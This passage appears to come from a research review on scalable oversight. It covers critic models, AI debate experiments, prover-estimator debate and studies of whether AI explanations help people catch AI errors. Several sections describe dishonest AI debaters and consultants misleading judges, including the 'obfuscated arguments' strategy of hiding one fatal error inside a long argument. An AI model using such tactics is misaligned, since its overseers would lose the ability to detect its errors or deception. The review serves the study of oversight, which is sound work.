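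McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater judged only 6% of "flawless" answers to be that poor. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT had selected suspicious answers, and some of it could be because the critiques persuaded the contractors.

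A less publicized experiment in the paper's appendix tested people's judgement directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that worked and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. Being more suspicious in general could not raise their scores, because one solution was always right. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find failures that people couldn't easily spot, and the critic missed them too. The critic was an early model about the size of GPT-4 and wrote only one critique per solution, so a current model might do much better.

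### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which the judge must answer a question about a science-fiction story without reading it.

1. The judge sees two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and states how likely each is to be right.
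2. Two debaters who have the story each write an opening statement for the answer they have been assigned.
3. The debaters then take turns replying to each other. They can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marks as genuine.
4. Between rounds, the judge can ask questions and revise the probabilities, then either stop or continue at a small cost.

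The judge's score is

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who continues for two rounds and then gives 90% to the right answer scores about −0.25, but giving 90% to the wrong answer would score about −3.4. Judges therefore do best on average by stating their real beliefs and stopping when another round is unlikely to change those beliefs much.

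Proponents of debate expect honest debaters to have an advantage because a dishonest debater's claims must be consistent with everything the opponent can quote, so a single contradiction may be enough to expose a lie. This advantage exists if lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case training models to win debates should also teach them to avoid false claims that an opponent could expose.

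### Experiments with and without the text

The earliest of these experiments with human judges found no benefit from adding written arguments to quotations. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a story of roughly 5,000 words. All could look at the story. Some also saw short quotations that writers had selected to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. Workers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments and least accurate when they saw only the story.

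The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw the story and quotations chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not significant. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, judges made mistakes at almost the same rate with and without arguments.

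Michael and colleagues got a better result with judges who had no access to the story. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The experts were mostly members of New York University's debate team. Judges were 84% accurate with debates and 74% accurate with consultancies (p = 0.04), and debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% with debates and 80% with consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

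*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each turn, and the researchers used the one a second model judged most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debates, 78% with consultancies and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

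| | Could judges see the story? | Comparison condition | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, for five minutes | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | Human consultant | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | No | GPT-4 consultant | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | No | GPT-4-Turbo consultant | 78% | 88% |
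| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | No | No help | 60% | 88% |

### What could explain the conflicting results

Access to the story is probably the most important difference. A judge who can search the text needs the debate less, and reading the arguments takes time away from searching. A judge without the story learns about it only through the experts, so the debate supplies new information, as the passages did in González and colleagues' experiment.

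The experiments also differ in what they compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues' judges had genuine quotations even when they saw no arguments. In the two positive experiments, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, debaters could use quotations that software had checked against the story, but neither experiment tested human judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues' results suggest that the quotations could account for a good part of the benefit. Khan and colleagues expect debate to depend on verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent an alternative story that the judge couldn't check.

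Consultancy is also a fairly easy condition to beat. When human consultants defended wrong answers, they convinced judges 40% of the time. The overall accuracy of 74% then implies that judges accepted about 88% of right answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.43. A person who hears two arguments can pick the stronger one instead of deciding whether a single argument is strong enough. If the two arguments are independent, the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either does alone, and the chance of picking the right one is

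Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(1.01) ≈ 84%

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a proportion. This is the same accuracy that judges achieved with debates. The whole advantage over consultancy could therefore come from hearing both sides, without any contribution from the rebuttals. In their review of earlier debate experiments, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report that additional turns did not improve results further.

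The length of a debate may also matter. Parrish and colleagues limited each opening argument to 500 characters, and workers had 90 seconds to read two of them, check the quotations and search the story. Sessions in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,000 words, and judges decided when to stop, but a third of their mistakes in debates came when they stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds.

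GPT-4 may have failed to help judges as human debaters did because it was less skilled at debating. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the humans and often repeated itself. It was also poor at lying, convincing judges only 13% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, so an opponent had less to expose. Even among the human debaters, the honest one had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

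Khan and colleagues studied persuasive skill more systematically, using language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, while more persuasive consultants, who argue unopposed, made the judges less accurate. If this holds for people, one-sided explanations will become more dangerous as models improve, and debates more useful.

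*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It compares how well language models and people persuade others of true and false claims in conversation. Arguing for a true claim gave the models a smaller advantage than it gave people, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. When listeners were initially unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy, but they show that a fluent argument is not always more convincing when its claim is true.

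### Which kind of help raters can use

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested several kinds of assistance on a more realistic task, in which raters decided whether single sentences from a chatbot's replies were accurate. Unlike the QED raters, they could search the web. One sentence, from a reply about why some lakes are green, stated that certain elements act as fertilizers for algae.

An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was 87.7% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average rater, but on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was 60.5% accurate and people did better. The researchers tested assistance on these 280 sentences, with about 72 raters for each of ten conditions.

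The table compares three of the conditions. As with the melanoma photographs, raters who were wrong when the AI was wrong gave the same verdict as the AI, though raters in the first two columns never saw its verdict. The 55% and the values of d′ are calculated from the other figures.

| | No assistance | Search results and quotations | Quotations, reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the AI when it was right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
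| Same verdict as the AI when it was wrong | 38.5% | 36.0% | about 55% |
| Accuracy | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.95 |

Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict mostly made raters agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

The researchers also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw two full explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than with no assistance. The raters did not rely too much on the AI, but they did not benefit from it either. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other condition. The explanations did not respond to each other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

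The benefit of the quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. Of nine kinds of assistance, only quotations produced a significant improvement (p = 0.023), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. When the researchers paid bonuses for accuracy, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and raters without help scored 68.9%, not a significant difference. In a later round, after raters had gained practice, quotations no longer helped. In that round, raters were significantly less accurate when shown the AI's verdict and confidence with its evidence and reasoning than when given no assistance.

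People still added something to the AI's judgements. When the researchers used the AI's verdict for the sentences it was confident about and the majority verdict of several raters for the other 280, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those raters had search results and quotations, though some of the raters had taken part before. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which may have inflated these figures. In a broader set of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points from combining human and AI judgements. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even choosing perfectly between them would have added at most 8.9 points.

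### Debates about claims on which people already have opinions

People often already have strong views about health or politics, unlike judges of a science-fiction story, who start without an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, acted as two debaters or as a single consultant that was right about half the time.

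Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates but changed little with consultancies, from 61.4% to 60.0%. According to figures calculated from the paper's results, judges agreed with 62% of the consultant's right positions before the conversation and 84% afterwards. For wrong positions, agreement rose from 39% to 63%. Their ability to tell right positions from wrong ones hardly changed (d′ went from 0.58 to 0.67). Like many of the written justifications in earlier experiments, the consultant's arguments therefore made judges more likely to agree whether the position was right or wrong.

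Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debates. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant. Consultancy was again the only comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the opposing arguments from the effect of the extra sources they cited.

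*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measures people's beliefs before and after debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this second rise as a transfer of the benefit, but with a p-value of 1.0, it is not evidence of transfer. Debate helped the judges but did not make them reliable, since they still got more than 40% of questions wrong.

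### A long argument with one hidden flaw

In a debate about a short story, an honest debater can often win by quoting a single sentence. *Debate update*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates they ran with human judges and debaters, improving the rules to stop various tricks. They found that a dishonest debater could still often build a longer argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution for it.

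*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor within a certain range. Only one of these is false. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, so the honest debater cannot tell which smaller claim is false. Challenging one at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it.

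The judge cannot solve this by becoming more or less trusting. Accepting every argument in which nobody can find a flaw means accepting the false claim, while rejecting all such arguments means also rejecting the same argument when the number really is prime. The two cases look alike to a judge who has only the argument and the failed challenges, so d′ is close to zero.

Asking for shorter arguments may not work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer through a fairly short computation that becomes impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge. Breaking the problem into smaller claims and examining only some of them saves the judge from reading everything, but it also makes it possible to hide an error. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest debater's strategy can be easy to carry out but infeasible to refute.

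The experiments with human judges have barely tested this objection. Michael and colleagues classed only 4% of the wrongly judged debates as hard to follow, but the debates were about short stories, which leave little room for such arguments. The programming contest problems are a closer test, because a long program can fail for one obscure reason, and critiques did not help there. Saunders and colleagues found a similar problem in their models, which could sometimes classify a summary as poor without being able to identify the flaw.

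One reply is to change the honest debater's task. In prover-estimator debate, one debater still splits the problem into smaller claims, but the opponent gives a probability for each one instead of having to find the false one. The first debater must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. In the prime number example, the opponent could give every small claim the same high probability of being true while still doubting that all 1,000 are. The dishonest debater can exploit this only if they know where the false claim is, and in that case challenging the estimate starts to expose it. The protocol has a mathematical proof, but the proof requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny errors in these probabilities, and some true claims may have no such argument.

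*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI systems work together, rather than compete, to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This should help when the disagreement comes down to a few checkable points, but in the prime number example nobody can find the point that matters.

Oversight may also become harder as AI systems get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

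People can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on limits, in each round, on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 30% and 20%, a false claim survives one round at most half the time and five independent rounds at most about 3% of the time. But if one false claim is hidden among 1,000, checking one at random misses it 99.9% of the time. The argument then has about a 98% chance of surviving 20 rounds, even if the person makes no mistakes.

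## Why the results differ: pooled analyses and the cost of checking

Explanations have helped people catch errors in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally done harm. Several meta-analyses have pooled such experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between experiments. The average effect on accuracy is close to zero, but it combines explanations that let people check an answer with explanations that don't. The effort of checking seems to account for much of the variation, though not all.

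### Pooled effects of adding an explanation

Meta-analyses usually report a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a standardized difference of 0.1 means the groups' average accuracy differs by one percentage point.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) searched for experiments on AI explanations and found nine articles on classification tasks that reported enough detail to pool. Six of them tested an AI's predictions with and without an explanation, giving 11 comparisons. On average, the explanation added 0.07 standard deviations, which did not differ significantly from zero. Two of the comparisons tested only confidence figures, which the researchers counted as explanations.

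The effect varied so widely that Schemmer and colleagues estimate the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were ten points, that would range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven. The largest gain in their sample, 1.36, came from a study of insulin doses with only about 15 people per group.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled three times as many articles. Explanations improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The improvement was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which was not significant, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect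 fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

Five of Haag's 68 comparisons produced most of the variation beyond chance. When Haag removed them, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%, while the average effect hardly changed. The size of the drop suggests that most of the explanations tested had similarly small effects, although removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

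Haag included only three kinds of explanation: those that show which features or words influenced a prediction, those that give similar examples, and those that say what would have changed the prediction. The effects of the three kinds did not differ significantly. The analysis did not cover evidence passages, written justifications or debates, so its average is weak evidence of their effects.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That shortfall was 0.25 when the AI's output came with explanations and 0.21 when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

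| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 11 comparisons | 68 comparisons | 370 effect sizes |
| Effect of adding an explanation | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.04 (calculated) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.15 to 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.16 | not reported |
| Variation beyond chance | 57% | 50% | 97.7% (in all results) |

The estimate of −0.04 has the weakest evidence of the three. The other two come from experiments that assigned people to see an explanation or not, whereas this one largely compares separate experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give less attention to explanations, but their data don't support going that far. They recorded only whether an explanation was present, so the effects of useful and misleading explanations would cancel out.

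The relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research group, in which the AI was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Non-experts overseeing an AI are usually worse at the task than the AI is, as were the people judging hotel reviews.

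### Newer experiments with language models

Most of the AI systems in these analyses were simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (−0.35).

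In this analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The gain is relative to people working without AI, so the result does not necessarily contradict the earlier analyses. Bansal and colleagues pointed out about earlier studies that people also increase this gain by simply agreeing with an AI that performs better than they do. The experiments with explanations may also have used better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

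### What an average of accuracy conceals

None of the four analyses reports how often people accepted wrong answers. Pooling accuracy can hide a large increase in such acceptance, because the effect of accepting more AI answers on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong.

In the earlier invented example, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 20. That would raise accuracy by 4.8 points in an experiment where 20% of the answers were wrong, but lower it by 4.5 points in one where 50% were wrong. A meta-analysis that weighted the two experiments equally would report an average gain of 0.15 points and considerable disagreement between them, even though people behaved identically in both and missed many more errors when they had the explanation.

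This probably explains some of the variation in the real analyses. Haag wanted to examine the AI's accuracy as a possible cause, but most studies did not report the necessary information or were too similar.

In the insulin study, according to Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw explanations followed the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was right, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw none. In another study, people judged whether online comments were toxic. Highlighting the suspicious words made them miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, so their accuracy stayed about the same.

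A null result can also mean that nothing changed. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) report that people could to some extent tell when the AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly affect this ability. Average accuracy cannot distinguish this case from the insulin study, even though people became more willing to accept errors only in the insulin study.

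### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore its answer. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

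The maze resembles the problems computer scientists call NP-complete. Finding a solution to such a problem may take a computer exponentially long, but checking a proposed solution is quick. An explanation can exploit the same difference between finding and checking.

If people can check perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Someone who accepts the AI's answer when it is right, and otherwise works alone, has an accuracy of

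a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. If the AI and the person are both right 80% of the time, and the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the result is 96%.

Most explanations do not offer this kind of check. A chart may show exactly how a model calculated that someone will commit another crime, but nobody can use it to find out whether they will. Fok and Weld write that such explanations mislead when the AI gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. In the second case, a person who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer, and even a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem.

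Verification can also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that it has none. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. If the AI must say which of three exits has the shortest route, a path drawn to one exit does not show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect drawing the shortest path to every exit to solve this. That would let the person compare the three lengths, but they would still have to trust that no shorter path to any of the exits existed.

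The account fits many of the experiments in earlier sections. Wikipedia passages gave people facts to check an answer against, and people found most planted errors in short chains of arithmetic or logic. But an accurate description of a mole could still leave the diagnosis uncertain.

### When a check is worth the effort

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They argue that in many earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an argument about a passage may be no quicker than reading the passage.

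An invented example shows how the choice works. An AI is wrong 20% of the time. A person can accept its answer at once, solve the problem in 10 minutes, or check the explanation. A check catches 90% of errors, and the person then solves the problem. For simplicity, the person always solves it correctly and never rejects a right answer. If c is the time a check takes, s the time to solve the problem, d the share of errors that a check catches and L the harm from an accepted error, also in minutes, the average costs are

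accepting = e × L

checking = c + e × d × s + e × (1 − d) × L

The table gives the average cost in minutes for two explanations, one that takes a minute to check and one that takes seven.

| | Error costs 10 minutes | Error costs 30 minutes | Error costs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Solve the problem | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Check, one-minute explanation | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
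| Check, seven-minute explanation | 9.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 |

Checking the slow explanation is never the best choice when an error loses the user 10, 30 or 100 minutes. Accepting the answer takes less time overall if an error loses 10 or 30 minutes, and solving the problem takes less if it loses 100. The slow check takes less time than both accepting and solving only if an error loses between about 49 and 60 minutes, whereas the quick check does so between about 16 and 360 minutes.

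Checking costs less than accepting when

c < e × d × (L − s)

If an error wastes 30 minutes, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 3.6 minutes. If the AI improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 22 seconds. A one-minute check is then no longer worthwhile, so a sensible person would stop checking and miss every remaining error.

Someone who accepts an AI's error has not necessarily made a bad decision. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Relying on the AI is reasonable for that person, even though it will occasionally lead to a bad outcome. Fok and Weld recommend judging people by whether they rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what they know. An organization that wants its overseers to catch rare errors needs a different standard, and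 has to make checking easy or reward it.

A non-expert usually has to ask someone else to solve the problem, which may take hours and require a fee. The person who checks an answer may also not be the one harmed if it is wrong. For example, a rater who earns a flat fee per answer loses almost nothing by accepting a wrong one, even if it does great harm later.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, any path it showed went through a wall.

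In the main experiment, 340 people saw the AI's suggestion either alone or with its path highlighted. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Without highlights, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. As predicted, highlights made no difference on easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit themselves, but reduced overreliance on hard ones.

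Accuracy on the hard mazes also rose, so a general drop in acceptance is an unlikely explanation. Because 80% of the suggestions were right, an equal drop in acceptance of right and wrong suggestions would have lowered accuracy. Accuracy could rise only if acceptance of wrong suggestions fell more than four times as much, in percentage points, as acceptance of right ones.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out as directions ("left, left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong suggestions with directions than with highlights. Although the directions described the same path as the highlights, they were no better than giving no explanation.

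In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But even if 18% of people could be fooled at least once, a group of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

In an experiment with 114 people and hard mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The last experiment measured the monetary value people placed on explanations, which was higher when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

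The mazes were an unusually favourable test. Every right suggestion came with a valid path and every wrong one with a path through a wall, so a person who checked the paths for walls could catch every error without rejecting any right answers. The check also required no specialist knowledge, whereas an overseer reading an explanation about a drug or a legal rule may not know enough to recognize a flaw in it.

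### Making people think first

Another approach is to make blind acceptance harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements as people make a decision. They suspected that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely study each explanation.

They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals. The task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested four replacements, with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. One group had no AI, and two groups saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups had one of these forcing functions:

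- They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- They had to make their own decision first, and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image.

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so forcing may be least helpful to the overseers most inclined to accept answers without thinking.

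People may have followed fewer incorrect suggestions partly because they accepted fewer suggestions overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion does not always help either. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

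A compulsory wait reduces the time people save by accepting an AI's answer without checking it, but it does not make the explanation easier to check. People who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one will not gain much from another 30 seconds of reading.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of verification. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted rules, so the check works even if nobody understands the proof.

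According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had helped find. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Those checks did not depend on whether the proof was clear or persuasive, or on whether it reflected how Claude had found the result.

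The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to confirm that themselves. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A statement limited to zeros up to some enormous height would look similar and be much easier to prove, and the program would accept its proof too. A mistake in the definition of the zeta function could also turn the theorem into a different one.

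The person therefore has to check only a short statement and the definitions behind it, instead of millions of lines. This saves a mathematician a huge amount of work, but a non-expert cannot check even the statement and definitions, and has to rely on people who can. As with a maze path, the check works in only one direction, because the theorem may still be true if the program rejects a proof of it.

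Few of the questions overseers face have been stated formally. A program can check whether software meets a precise specification, but nobody has written a specification for what makes a job applicant suitable or a mole harmless.

### Results that the account explains poorly

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance on the AI in medium mazes, but the reduction in their experiment was not statistically clear. The estimate was in the predicted direction and about half as large as for hard mazes, so the effect may have been too small to detect. The researchers suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough. But people relied on the AI more on medium mazes than on easy ones, so the extra effort of solving them was evidently already affecting behavior. Without a way to predict how hard a task must be before highlights help, the theory is difficult to refute.

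People also miss errors that are easy to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants accepted wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, although comparing two numbers would have exposed the problem. Participants may not have known that a quick check was available. If so, the effort of checking includes noticing what to check, and an experimenter can't easily measure that part beforehand.

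The coloured highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested made checking faster, but people caught fewer errors, perhaps because the colours mostly marked facts that the model had copied correctly. Faster checking can therefore do harm if it leads people to stop before they reach the errors.

Results on law school admission questions also differ more than the account would predict. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations, while Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from a model's explanations, even though readers could check the questions in both studies. This may be because only the explanations that helped covered all four options.

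Calibrated confidence figures are the clearest exception. Knowing that the AI is 41% confident doesn't let people verify its answer, but such figures raised accuracy in the experiment by González and colleagues because the AI was wrong more often when its confidence was low. Any feature of an explanation that tends to accompany errors can help in the same way, even if it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment on the fat content of meals in which examples helped people recognize the AI's mistakes, though people can hardly verify one meal's fat content by looking at other meals.

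Fok and Weld partly allow for this by accepting that an explanation can reveal a glaring fault in the AI's reasoning. But they classified past explanations as verifiable or not after the results were known, which makes it easy to call an explanation verifiable because it worked. A stricter test would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each explanation, then use those measurements to predict which explanations will help a new group accept fewer wrong answers.
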